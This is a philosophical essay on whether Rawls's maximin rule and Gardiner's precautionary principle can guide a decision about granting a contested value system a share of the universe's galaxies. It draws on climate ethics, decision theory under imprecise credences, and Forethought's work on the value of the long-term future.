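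The requirement of realism is easier to meet, since the feared outcomes come from mainstream science. Gardiner cites two limits on warming proposed by Brian O'Neill and Michael Oppenheimer. A limit of 2°C above the 1990 level was meant to protect the West Antarctic ice sheet, and a limit of 3°C over a century was meant to prevent a shutdown of the ocean circulation that supports the Gulf Stream. At the time, the IPCC projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C over the century, so both limits lay well within the range.

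Even if all the conditions hold, they do not determine how much to do. Gardiner recommends starting with measures that save money or cost little, and admits that, beyond that, it is hard to say how to balance present and future needs. He offers the two temperature limits only as a starting point for discussion.

### Outside the original position

Rawls could stipulate that his parties were ignorant, had identical interests and faced a short list of options. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that climate policy has none of these features. They mainly criticise the philosopher Henry Shue, who applied Rawls's reasoning to a choice between ambitious and unambitious cuts in emissions, but much of their criticism also applies to Gardiner.

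Rawls's parties all face the same decision, so one of them can stand in for the rest, but no single party can do this in climate policy. For example, the government of a poor country may care about its people but not know how much rich countries will cut their emissions. Its safest course may be to develop as quickly as possible, using cheap domestic coal, so that its people can cope with whatever warming comes. But if every poor country did this, the result would be catastrophic, so governments that each followed maximin correctly could together cause the outcome they most fear.

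The people who pay for a precaution may also not be the people it protects. A party in the original position gives up its own possible gains, whereas people alive today would pay for emissions cuts that mostly benefit later generations. Shue recognises that this turns a question of prudence into one of morality. The condition on gains then becomes ambiguous, because officials find it easy to care little about gains that other people would lose. To justify a precaution to the people who pay for it, officials would have to show that those people can reasonably do without the gains they lose.

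The options are also much less clear than Rawls's principles. It is unclear which policy "ambitious mitigation" refers to, or what its worst outcome would be. Steigleder and colleagues doubt that anyone knows in detail how to run a world economy without fossil fuels. Making ammonia, plastics, steel and cement produces 31% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, more than generating electricity does. Cutting these emissions too fast could leave billions of people short of energy, so the supposedly safe option might also have an intolerable worst outcome. Steigleder and colleagues' pessimism about wind and solar power is open to dispute. But to claim that precaution secures a decent life for everyone, Gardiner needs an actual plan that would do so.

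Real officials also have some evidence and can collect more. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, points out that they can nearly always delay a decision to learn more about the risks, though delay has its own downsides. The parties in the original position cannot do this, because the veil of ignorance does not lift while they deliberate. Partial evidence also makes it less obvious why anyone should focus on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk justifies the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. If so, officials could give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they could estimate the probabilities fairly well.

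Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate ethics should give up precautionary principles of this kind and weigh the competing risks directly. Gardiner could keep his principle, because it applies only if its conditions hold, but he would have more trouble keeping climate change as its leading example.

### Few cases, and easy ones

Steel argues that Gardiner avoids incoherence but ends up with a trivial principle, because Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a cheap precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe that might otherwise happen, many decision rules will recommend it, including rules that often conflict with maximin. The core cases therefore give little guidance about which rule to follow in harder ones. Critics like Sunstein add that serious environmental decisions involve painful trade-offs, so a principle limited to cheap and certain precautions is true but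 useless.

The earlier table for D illustrates the point about rival rules. Minimax regret, an alternative to maximin, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Excluding D falls short by 0.099 if D is right. Including D at a 10% share falls short by 0.1 + 0.1*k* if D is abhorrent. At *k* = 20 the shortfalls are 0.099 and 2.1, so minimax regret excludes D, as does maximin. At *k* = 1 they are 0.099 and 0.2, so minimax regret still excludes D, but maximin includes it. The case of *k* = 20 alone gives no way to tell which rule to trust at *k* = 1.

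Part of the complaint depends on how Steel states the conditions. In his summary, nothing is known about the probabilities and the precaution costs almost nothing. Gardiner also allows for probabilities that people have but should sharply discount, and he replied to Sunstein that an expensive precaution can still sacrifice little that matters. More cases qualify on Gardiner's wording, including some hard ones, but widening the principle in this way means that people will disagree about which gains matter.

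That disagreement arises most obviously in climate policy, and Bognar (2011) raised the general question in the title of an article, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?* A critic can accept that warming might be catastrophic and that nobody knows how likely this is, and still deny that the forgone gains matter little, since growth is a way out of poverty for a family without electricity. The economist Jonathan Aldred has suggested that the condition should instead hold if some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. This would cover climate change even if the gains were valuable. But it comes close to assuming what the principle was meant to show, since anyone who accepts that no gain could compensate for a catastrophe hardly needs persuading to avoid it.

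### Whether precaution has a core

Gardiner hoped that the cases meeting his conditions would form a core from which people could work outwards. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects this idea and argues that a handful of precautionary practices in navigation together match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. Different practices suit different stages, from noticing a problem to resolving it, and they can't be ranked from weak to strong. For example, a captain who slows down in fog may be giving herself time to find out what lies ahead, which she can do without ranking the worst outcomes of a fixed list of options.

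Even with a fixed list, people disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would help. The chemical's harm to animals that drink the water is valued at −5, and the death of the lake at −12.

| Option | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
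|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because that falls short of the best result by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, but other writers defend minimax regret as the better account of precaution.

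Steel objects to giving up on unity. He argues that if there are many precautionary principles, something must make them all precautionary, and that otherwise treaties calling for precaution are empty. This is a fair demand, but a loose answer may satisfy it. Slowing down in fog, insuring a house and cutting emissions are all ways of guarding against serious harm before we are sure it will happen, and guarding against harm in this way does not commit anyone to maximin. Gardiner can still say that maximin is the right rule where his conditions hold. His further claim that these cases are the centre of precaution has much less support.

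### What counts as realistic

Gardiner's requirement of realism seems to conflict with the condition on probabilities. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that we cannot call an outcome realistic if we know nothing about how likely it is, and that if we have evidence that it is realistic, we can attach at least a rough probability to it. He concludes that the condition should require only that probabilities be unclear, not absent. For instance, scientists might say that the chance of an ice sheet having already become unstable is between 1% and 18%, which is enough to take the danger seriously but too vague for a precise calculation of costs and benefits.

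Officials still need to know how much evidence is enough. The philosopher David Resnik would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based on considerations like coherence, precedent and analogy with known cases. He accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Hopster proposes a minimum level of evidence for every threat, whatever its size. Fears about the health effects of 5G networks do not meet it, so the enormous harm some people imagine does not count. Above that level, the worse the possible harm, the less evidence he requires. He admits that the boundary is vague, but thinks there are clear cases on either side.

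J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson argue that no such threshold can handle doubts about the evidence itself. Suppose a model gives an 18% chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and scientists are only 50% confident in the model. Multiplying the two gives 9%. Less confidence in the model would lower the result further, so greater uncertainty makes precaution harder to justify, which seems backwards.

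Hopster accepts the multiplication and says the puzzle comes from letting the outcome vary. Doubts about a forecast of one metre of sea-level rise may give us reason to worry about two metres. But if we fix on one worst case, weaker evidence for it should make us take it less seriously. This seems right but incomplete, because multiplying alone leaves out the chance of the same outcome if the model is wrong. If that chance were 30%, the total would be 9% plus half of 30%, or 24%, which is higher than the model's own figure. Distrust of a model lowers the probability of disaster only if disaster is less likely when the model is wrong than when it is right.

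### Value systems and Gardiner's core cases

The choice about D resembles Gardiner's core cases in some ways. No record of past cases shows how often value systems like D turn out to be right, the harm from wrongly including D could be immense, and a division of space might be as irreversible as the loss of an ice sheet. The requirement of realism is harder to apply, because it must be credible both that D's holders would use their share as their opponents fear and that this use would be abhorrent. Resnik's criteria can help assess the holders' behaviour, since there may be precedents for it, but not the moral claim. People can invent a moral theory to condemn almost anything as easily as they can invent a disaster.

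People who disagree about climate policy can still agree that famine and flooded cities are bad. With D, the feared outcome is the one its holders most want, and the dispute is about whether that outcome is a catastrophe.

Excluding D also does not secure the kind of minimum that Gardiner describes, because it leaves a universe worth 0.01 if D is right. A householder who buys insurance and never has a fire still has a house. Exclusion looks like insurance if we compare only the differences between the options at *k* = 20, since it gives up 0.099 if D is right and avoids a loss of 2.1 if D is abhorrent.

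Postponing the division is a closer match to Gardiner's luxury goods, since even a very long delay would put few galaxies out of reach. But waiting guarantees nothing about the eventual division, and it works only if nobody claims the galaxies in the meantime. Anyone with the power to prevent such claims might also be able to keep the galaxies for themselves.

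## The first condition: whether the probabilities are unusable

Rawls would allow maximin only where people have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. A decision about D involves a moral probability, that D's aims are right rather than abhorrent, and an empirical one, that D's holders would use their share to pursue those aims. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, makes the same distinction. People are morally uncertain about a future if they would not know how good it was even after learning every relevant fact about it, and empirically uncertain if they do not know those facts.

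In the earlier table, D's holders always act on D's aims, so the only uncertainty is moral. But their descendants might lose interest and let the resources go to waste. If this happens and D is right, including D yields only the 0.009 from everyone else's nine tenths, slightly less than the 0.01 from excluding D. Maximin would therefore exclude D whatever the value of *k*, even if the chance of their losing interest were one in a billion.

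A chooser with a usable probability for how D's holders will behave can avoid this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they stay loyal to their aims and a 10% chance that they waste their share. At *k* = 1, the expected value of including D is then 0.099 if D is right and 0.81 if D is abhorrent. Maximin applied only to the moral question includes D, as it did before. So a usable empirical probability can settle the choice even when the moral probability is unusable.

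### Risk, uncertainty and the Bayesian reply

Rawls uses a familiar distinction between risk and uncertainty. A choice involves risk if there is objective evidence for the probabilities, such as an insurer's tables of past deaths, and uncertainty if the only basis for them is intuitive and sketchy. Rawls wants probabilities to rest on established facts. These can be frequencies, but he would also accept evidence about how strongly different tendencies push towards an outcome.

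Rawls's standard rules out probabilities that come from ignorance alone. Under the principle of insufficient reason, people with no evidence should treat every possibility as equally likely. For example, Laplace held that if we draw a ball from one of two urns and have no idea which, we should start by giving each urn an even chance. If we apply the principle to D and list only two possibilities, "right" and "abhorrent", our credence that D is right is 1/2. It drops to 1/3 if we add the possibility that D is merely pointless, and to 1/10 if we instead list D alongside nine incompatible rivals. Nothing about D has changed, so Rawls seems right to discount such figures.

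Harsanyi thinks nobody can avoid using subjective probabilities. Besides the election bets described earlier, he appeals to a theorem that anyone whose choices satisfy a few postulates of rationality acts as if they were maximising expected utility on some set of probabilities. One postulate is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another is that a person should prefer a given chance of a better prize to the same chance of a worse one.

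These two are hard to deny, but the standard theorems also assume that a person can rank any two options, which is more doubtful. Suppose you cannot choose between a $100 bet that D is right and a $100 bet that it is not. If you were exactly indifferent, an extra dollar on one side would make you prefer that side. If the extra dollar makes no difference, you have no ranking of the two bets, and this is not obviously irrational.

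D also differs from an election because nobody could ever find out whether it is right, whereas election results show over time who is good at predicting them. The chooser still has to include or exclude D, and at *k* = 1 an expected-value maximiser with a credence above 0.67 would include it. But Rawls requires evidence for the probability, and acting as if one had that credence doesn't provide any.

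In the revised edition, Rawls grants that Bayesians have a strong case for using intuitive knowledge systematically instead of haphazardly. But he objects to resting a fundamental decision on a hunch when one has to justify it to others, and says we should distrust such calculations "unless there is no other way out". His parties have another way out, because they can choose principles that protect everyone's liberties. Someone deciding about D has no fallback that good, since exclusion leaves only 0.01 if D is right. By Rawls's reasoning, that person has a better excuse for using shaky probabilities than his parties do.

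### Credences in moral views

A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. We cannot check moral credences this way, because there is no agreed list of moral views that turned out to be correct. No future observation will show whether someone who gave a credence of 0.7 to every moral view they found attractive is an excellent judge or a terrible one.

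Expert opinion does not supply the missing probabilities. Rozendal remarks that moral philosophers may seem to agree on very little, but most theories imply that humanity's survival is better than its extinction if the future would be very good. Rights theorists, contractarians, virtue ethicists and nearly all consequentialists can accept this. But Rozendal also notes that many of these theories had to be expanded to fit the intuition that future generations matter. Their agreement therefore mostly shows that the intuition is popular.

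The chooser is also judging a rival, since excluding D leaves D's tenth of the universe to everyone else, the chooser included. At *k* = 1, maximizing expected value means including D at a credence of 0.7 and excluding it at 0.6, and people can easily persuade themselves to lower a credence by 0.1 when they stand to gain from it. D's holders might look at the same arguments and arrive at 0.95. We could ask a third party, but any third party has values too and probably wants a share.

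If people approve of a practice because they believe certain animals feel no pain, research on those animals could undermine their view. But a value system consists of ultimate aims, and someone who wants galaxies full of temples for their own sake may not be making any factual claim that an astronomer or biologist could test.

Still, we seem to know something about which value systems are more likely to be right. One that values cruelty for its own sake is less likely to be right than one that gives weight to the welfare of everyone who can suffer. Most people are surer of this than of any forecast about next year's economy. Rawls might object that this comparison is not an established fact about the world. Yet he tests his own principles against considered moral judgements, such as that slavery is unjust. If such judgements can count for or against a theory of justice, it is hard to see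 why they cannot count for or against D.

A ranking of the probabilities can settle the decision without precise figures. Suppose that D's aims and everyone else's cannot both be right, and that the chooser thinks D is no more likely to be right than the others. The chooser's credence that D is right is then at most 0.5, which the table shows is too low to justify including D, even if D is harmless. Exclusion therefore has the higher expected value, whatever the exact credence and however large *k* is. Maximin does not use the ranking and would still give D its tenth at *k* = 1.

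The result is weaker if everyone else would make poor use of the universe. If they would achieve only a tenth of what is possible when their aims are right, the ranking settles the question of inclusion only when *k* is above about 0.9. For a less harmful D, a credence well below 0.5 can be enough for inclusion.

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) describes a formal way to represent incomplete rankings of this kind, using a set of probability functions instead of one. We count one event as at least as likely as another only if every function in the set agrees. If the functions disagree about which of two events is more likely, we leave the two unranked.

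Stewart also shows that a tempting rule fails even when we can make these comparisons. The rule rejects whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and treats both as acceptable if catastrophe is equally likely. Imagine two treaties with D, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Under the first, the catastrophe would most likely be a galaxy of prisons, and under the second, a galaxy of torture chambers. The rule treats both treaties as acceptable, but almost anyone would prefer the first. Stewart proves that the rule contradicts the principle behind this preference, which is that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. So we need to know how bad the catastrophe would be under each option, as well as which option is more likely to lead to one.

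This is a problem for the idea that a chooser only needs to know which side of a threshold a credence lies on, because the threshold itself may be unclear. At *k* = 20, the threshold in the table is 0.955, but giving both moralities the same range from best to worst lowered it to about 0.5. A chooser who was sure that D's credence lay between 0.6 and 0.9 would exclude D on the first scale and include it on the second. More evidence about D would resolve this only if it moved the whole range above 0.955 or below about 0.5.

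### What D's holders would do

The empirical probability is at least about something that will or will not happen. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, reviews reasons to doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities far ahead. Political and economic experts often predict badly, sometimes little better than chance. The few studies that compare short and long forecasts find that the longer ones are less accurate, and Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences now lead to enormous differences later.

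*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, collects further evidence. One study it cites found that forecasting even 30 years ahead is extremely difficult, because trends break. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts extend only two years ahead, and projections of population and climate stop after roughly 80 to 130 years. The preprint also uses Karl Popper's argument that history depends heavily on what people learn, which we cannot predict without already knowing it. D's holders could likewise learn something that changed their minds about it.

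From this, the preprint concludes that we may be completely ignorant about whether life in thousands or millions of years will be good or bad. It then gives the two possibilities equal probability. This step depends on the principle of insufficient reason, so Rawls would discount the result. The evidence for complete ignorance is also weaker than the preprint suggests. It quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts for 20 years and wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney quotes the same remark but suggests that Tetlock may be too pessimistic, because accuracy in his data falls towards chance but stays significantly above it.

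We need to predict how our choices will affect things that matter in the distant future. Some predictions about that future are easy but don't help with this. Tarsney is confident that in a billion years the observable universe will contain more than 100 stars and fewer than 10¹⁰⁰, but nobody can do much about the number of stars. He can also predict that if he shines a laser pointer at the sky, its photons will be crossing some distant region in a billion years, but this does not matter. Giving D's holders a tenth of the reachable galaxies is a better candidate for a useful prediction than most choices, since the effect is enormous and intended, and the holders may have announced what they plan to do.

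But the effect might fade. Tarsney considers the possibility that we could make a good state of affairs more likely a hundred years from now while hardly changing its probability a million years from now. In D's case, the holders' descendants could gradually come to want what everyone else wants.

Let *u* be the probability that D's holders use their share as D's aims direct, and suppose that otherwise they use it as everyone else would. Inclusion then gains 0.099*u* if D is right and loses (0.1 + 0.1*k*)*u* if D is abhorrent. Because *u* multiplies both the gain and the loss, it cancels, and the credence in D needed at *k* = 1 is 0.67 whether *u* is 90% or 1%. A low *u* shrinks the difference in expected value between the options but does not change which option has the higher expected value.

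The cancellation fails if D's holders might do something other than follow D or copy everyone else. If there is a 50% chance that they waste their share, the credence needed at *k* = 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.75. It rises further if they might do something worse. So the chooser needs some idea of what D's holders would do if they abandoned D, which is harder to estimate than whether they would abandon it.

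The length of time may matter less than it seems. If the first division of space became permanent, for the reasons Forethought gives, rivals could not easily take over D's share, which would remove one source of unpredictability. A constitution that nobody could undo might even bind D's holders to their original aims. Secure borders alone would not, because a group could defend its galaxies for a billion years and still change its religion many times.

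Philosophers call a more general version of this problem cluelessness. A donor to a malaria charity can estimate how many lives the money will save. But saving those lives will also affect population, politics and later events, and these indirect effects could outweigh the intended ones. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports two reactions to the proposal that the donor should estimate the total value of each option anyway and choose the best. Hilary Greaves calls this the sceptical response and accepts that it may be correct, but thinks that something deeper appears to be going on. Andreas Mogensen calls it naive, because he doubts that a precise value or probability distribution can reasonably summarise so much uncertainty.

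This worry applies less to the decision about D than to the donation, because the decision's largest effect is the intended one. Including D would also have indirect effects, which might include encouraging worse groups to demand shares or preventing a war in which everyone would lose far more than a tenth. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, and if they were comparable to the value of D's share, they could reverse the answer in either direction.

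*Should you go with your best guess*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that our estimates of such effects may have to be indeterminate. We might then have no reason to think that most interventions are good for the far future, or bad, or exactly neutral. This differs from giving good and bad outcomes equal probability, which would make their expected values cancel.

### Using a range of credences

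One way to represent this kind of indeterminacy is to replace a single credence with a range. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who says that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, we should not assign precise probabilities. He thinks we should instead have a family of credence functions whose spread reflects how indefinite the evidence is. Elga disagrees and holds that credences should be precise.

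A person with a range of credences needs a rule for acting on it. Under the lowest-expected-value rule, we calculate the expected value of each option at every credence in the range, and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an influential defence of this rule. Stewart mentions it under the name Γ-maximin, as one of several ways to prioritise avoiding the worst. The rule is the same as maximising expected value when the range is a single credence, and the same as maximin when the range runs from 0 to 1.

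If *k* = 1 and *p* is the credence that D is right, the expected value is 1 − 0.99*p* for excluding D and 0.8 − 0.691*p* for including it. The table gives the lowest values over three ranges.

| Credence that D is right | Lowest value of excluding D | Lowest value of including D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.406 | 0.385 | Exclude |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.247 | Include |
| 0 to 1 | 0.010 | 0.109 | Include |

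Becoming less certain about D can therefore give it a share. Both expected values fall as *p* rises, because if D is right, everyone else is using most of the universe badly. Each is therefore lowest at the top of the range, and the bottom makes no difference. D gets a share if the range is 0.01 to 0.7, but not if it is 0.65 to 0.66.

With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the rule includes D to guard against having misjudged it, even though exclusion has the higher expected value at every credence below 0.67, which is more than three quarters of the range. Some people will find this hard to accept. At *k* = 20, inclusion instead has its lowest expected value, −0.858, at the bottom of the range. Exclusion never falls below 0.208, so the same doubts about D now count against including it.

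Ranges of credences don't help fix the common scale, because this rule depends on the levels of outcomes just as maximin does. Adding 1 to both values that apply when D is right would make the rule exclude D at *k* = 1 with the range 0.2 to 0.8, by 1.002 to 0.862.

Another rule, maximality, permits any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every credence in the range. At *k* = 1, it permits only exclusion if the range is 0.2 to 0.6, but either option if the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that this rule, combined with the inscrutable indirect effects of our actions, is in tension with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed. For D, the rule means that a wide range of credences need not support caution and may permit either option.

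Ranges also cause trouble when choices come one after another. Suppose someone's credence that D is right runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and we offer them two bets. The first pays $15 if D is right and costs $10 if D is wrong. The second pays $15 if D is wrong and costs $10 if D is right. Each has a lowest expected value of −$5, so a person who applies the lowest-expected-value rule to each bet separately refuses both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person who knew both bets were coming could evaluate them together and accept. But a group dividing up the universe may face a long series of decisions it cannot foresee.

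Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises a more basic objection. People adopt ranges because a precise credence seems arbitrary when the evidence is vague, but the ends of a range can be just as arbitrary. With D, the choice at *k* = 1 depends on whether the top of the range is 0.66 or 0.68, and anyone who could justify one figure over the other would have little need for a range. Carr proposes that people instead be uncertain about what they ought to believe, and argues that this leads back to a kind of precise view. For example, a person who thought the evidence equally likely to support 0.2 or 0.8 could average the two and act on 0.5, which would exclude D.

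Carr's objection is strongest when the top of the range is close to the threshold. If the top is clearly below 0.67, we can exclude D at *k* = 1 without knowing exactly where the range ends.

### How far the condition holds

By Rawls's standard of established facts, the condition holds almost completely for the moral probability. But it holds only because the standard excludes considered moral judgements, which are most of the basis people have for comparing moralities. If we admit them, the condition largely fails for a value system that delights in cruelty. We may not know the exact probability that such a system is right, but we know it is low, and a large *k* raises the credence the system would need to be included. The condition also gives maximin little support when the chooser thinks D no more likely to be right than its rivals and everyone else would use the universe well. Every credence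 consistent with that belief favours excluding D, but maximin at *k* = 1 would still include it.

Value systems like a serious religion or an unfamiliar theory of welfare are better candidates for meeting this condition. A fair-minded outsider might assign such a system a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 and have no good reason to narrow the range. Forecasting what the holders' distant descendants would do adds doubt, although evidence about the group's past conduct and institutions can reduce it in the near term. The condition therefore holds in part for these systems, and Rawls requires no more than that if the other two conditions are strong enough.

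Even here, people who are sure that D's chance of being right is between 0.2 and 0.8 would have to ignore that knowledge to use maximin. The lowest-expected-value rule uses it and is still cautious. To prefer maximin, they would need a reason that does not depend on missing probabilities, such as a guaranteed minimum so good that further gains hardly matter.

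## The second condition: whether gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little

Rawls's parties can ignore further gains because their guaranteed minimum is a free society in which everyone has enough to make use of their freedom. Excluding D guarantees much less. At *k* = 20, where maximin excludes D, the chooser can be sure of only 0.01, a hundredth of what the universe could be worth. If D is right, giving it a 10% share would add 0.099, about ten times the guaranteed amount, and giving it everything would add 0.99.

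These numbers suggest an argument that exclusion violates the condition on gains:

1. The maximin rule favours excluding D.
2. If D was right, exclusion leaves a universe of little value.
3. The good that D's holders would have done with their share is then astronomical.
4. A chooser who accepts linear value cares about that good in proportion to its size.
5. The chooser therefore cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the condition fails.

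If the argument is sound, maximin recommends exclusion in a case where Rawls gives no reason to follow maximin. Excluding D might still be right, because at *k* = 20 it has the higher expected value for anyone whose credence in D is below 0.955. But that argument relies on probabilities, and maximin was supposed to make them unnecessary.

### How little exclusion guarantees

Step 1 holds only if *k* is above 8.9. At *k* = 1, maximin gives D its tenth, and the guaranteed minimum is 0.109. If D is abhorrent, exclusion is worth 1 and inclusion is worth 0.8, so the chooser can lose at most 0.2 by including D. That is a fifth of the universe, or about 4 billion galaxies, and a person with linear value will mind losing it. Still, it is less than twice the guaranteed minimum, whereas the gain forgone at *k* = 20 is ten times the minimum. The condition fails in both cases, but by much more when maximin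 excludes D.

Letting the chooser pick any share does not help. At *k* = 20, the best share for D under maximin is about 4.5%, which yields about 0.055 whether D is right or abhorrent. Giving D everything if it is right, or nothing if it is abhorrent, would have yielded 1, so the chooser ends up 0.945 short either way. At *k* = 1, the share is about 33%, the guaranteed minimum is 0.34 and the shortfall is 0.66.

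The second condition fails on Rawls's earlier wording, because a chooser with linear value who is guaranteed 0.01 would still want the other 99%. One might object to calling 0.01 "little", since on linear value it is as good as using 200 million galaxies perfectly and leaving the rest empty, which is vastly more than anyone has ever hoped for from politics. By that standard the guaranteeable level is quite satisfactory, which is all Rawls's 2001 wording requires. The earlier wording is the better test here, because the 2001 wording relies on trustees who act for people with limited needs.

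It is also doubtful that 0.01 is satisfactory. The same total could come from 20 billion galaxies that each achieve a hundredth of what they might. If value is linear, this is as good as 200 million perfect galaxies, but people in the 20 billion galaxies might find their lives barely worth living.

### Rawls's example of maximin going wrong

Rawls knew that maximin gives absurd advice when the possible gains are large enough, and he gave an example. In the following table, *n* can be any natural number.

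| | Circumstance A | Circumstance B |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | *n* |
| Option 2 | 1/*n* | 1 |

Maximin always selects option 2, because 1/*n* is greater than 0 however large *n* is. If *n* is 2, this looks reasonable. Option 2 gives 0.5 or 1, while option 1 gives 0 or 2, and a cautious person might well prefer to be sure of getting something. If *n* is 1,000, option 2 gives 0.001 or 1, while option 1 gives 0 or 1,000. If circumstance B has a probability of 1%, the expected value of option 1 is 10 and that of option 2 is about 0.011. A person following maximin therefore gives up an option with roughly 900 times the expected value in order to guarantee a thousandth of a unit.

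A little algebra shows how quickly this gets worse. If *p* is the probability of circumstance B, option 1 has the higher expected value whenever

*p* > 1 / (*n*² − *n* + 1).

The threshold is one third when *n* is 2 and about one in a million when *n* is 1,000. A person with almost no idea how likely circumstance B was could still be confident that its probability was more than one in a million. So the condition on probabilities might hold to a considerable degree and maximin would still be a bad rule.

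Rawls brings up the table while answering the objection that the difference principle makes the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better off depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He answers that the principle was never meant for such abstract possibilities. Social justice is not about handing out amounts of something at will among given individuals, and no substance can be shuffled from one person to another in every possible combination. In a society with equal liberties and fair opportunities, high earnings mostly cover the cost of training or meet the needs of organisations, and competition tends to reduce the differences as more people become educated. Real societies would therefore never face a choice between a billion dollars for some and a penny for others.

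Rawls also defends relying on facts of this kind. His principles need to work only for societies that could exist, given what we know of economics and psychology. Some philosophers think first principles should hold in all possible worlds, but Rawls says this would turn moral philosophy into the study of what an omnipotent deity should create.

This reply is fair for wages and taxes, but it does not apply to dividing the universe. Galaxies are the kind of substance that Rawls said social justice does not distribute, since a chooser could hand them out in any proportions to parties who already exist. Paying surgeons well gets people operated on, but giving a galaxy to D's holders need not benefit anyone else. So no general fact about economies prevents the situation in the table from arising.

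For example, suppose that D is harmless but may be worthless, and that the chooser is choosing between two treaties. Under treaty 1, D's holders receive every galaxy. Under treaty 2, they receive 20 million galaxies, people with different aims receive 20,000, and the rest stay empty. If D is worthless, treaty 1 yields nothing and treaty 2 yields a millionth of the possible value. If D is right, treaty 1 yields all the possible value and treaty 2 yields about a thousandth of it. These four payoffs are Rawls's for *n* = 1,000, each divided by 1,000.

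But anyone who can divide galaxies this freely can do better by giving D's holders everything except the 20,000 galaxies. The guaranteed minimum is still a millionth, and if D is right, the universe achieves nearly all its possible value. So as long as D is harmless, being able to divide galaxies this freely removes the dilemma as well as defeating Rawls's reply.

It does not remove the dilemma if D might be harmful. At *k* = 20, other people would have to hold more than 95% of the universe for the good they did to outweigh the harm D did with the rest. No division then comes close to the best result in both cases.

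### How much better the best uses might be

Step 2 of the argument assumes that if D is right, everyone else's use of resources is worth only 1% as much as D's. Forethought's 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia* gives some reasons to take such a gap seriously. Suppose people filled the universe with beings who felt constant bliss but had no friendships, knowledge or autonomy. A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, might consider this nearly perfect. Someone who thinks that a good life consists of friendship, knowledge and autonomy would say that people had wasted almost everything.

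The essay also offers a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, because one low score makes the whole product low. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, roughly fifteen times the average. More factors would widen the gap. However, the model assumes that the factors are independent, and a society that got one of them right might well be better at the others.

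Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a much stronger claim, which it calls the extremity of the best. The claim is that the most efficient uses of resources are over a thousand times as valuable, per unit, as almost all other likely uses. The exact version compares two averages over the ways future people might plausibly use resources. The first covers only uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the very best. The second covers the remaining good uses, excluding any that come close to the top 0.1%. The claim is true if the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

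One argument for this claim is bad because it ignores what people are likely to do with resources. The argument is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, so almost everything future people do with matter will probably be worthless too. But Forethought points out that General Motors makes working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The better evidence comes from reports of extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks. Forethought doubts that either would really have made the trade. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second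 most intense, but a ratio of two is far below a ratio of a thousand.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so it takes ever larger increases to produce the same difference in sensation. Some research finds a similar pattern for pleasant feelings. Forethought also asks readers to compare ten years as good as the best moments of their lives with three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing much. Most people would presumably choose the ten good years, which would mean they don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine it. There was no evolutionary pressure for humans to be capable of the greatest possible joy, because a few minutes of good fortune could never help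 an animal's prospects as much as a predator could harm them.

Forethought ends up agnostic. *No Easy Eutopia* leans further towards the claim, partly because someone unsure whether the best uses are extreme should still expect them to be extreme on average. Suppose you give equal credence to a gap of ten and a gap of a thousand, holding the value of ordinary uses fixed. The average gap is 505, about half the larger figure but fifty times the smaller one. But Forethought later noticed that anyone who accepts this reasoning should also give some credence to a gap of a hundred thousand, and some to ten billion. Unless those credences shrink as fast as the gaps grow, the most far-fetched possibility dominates the average.

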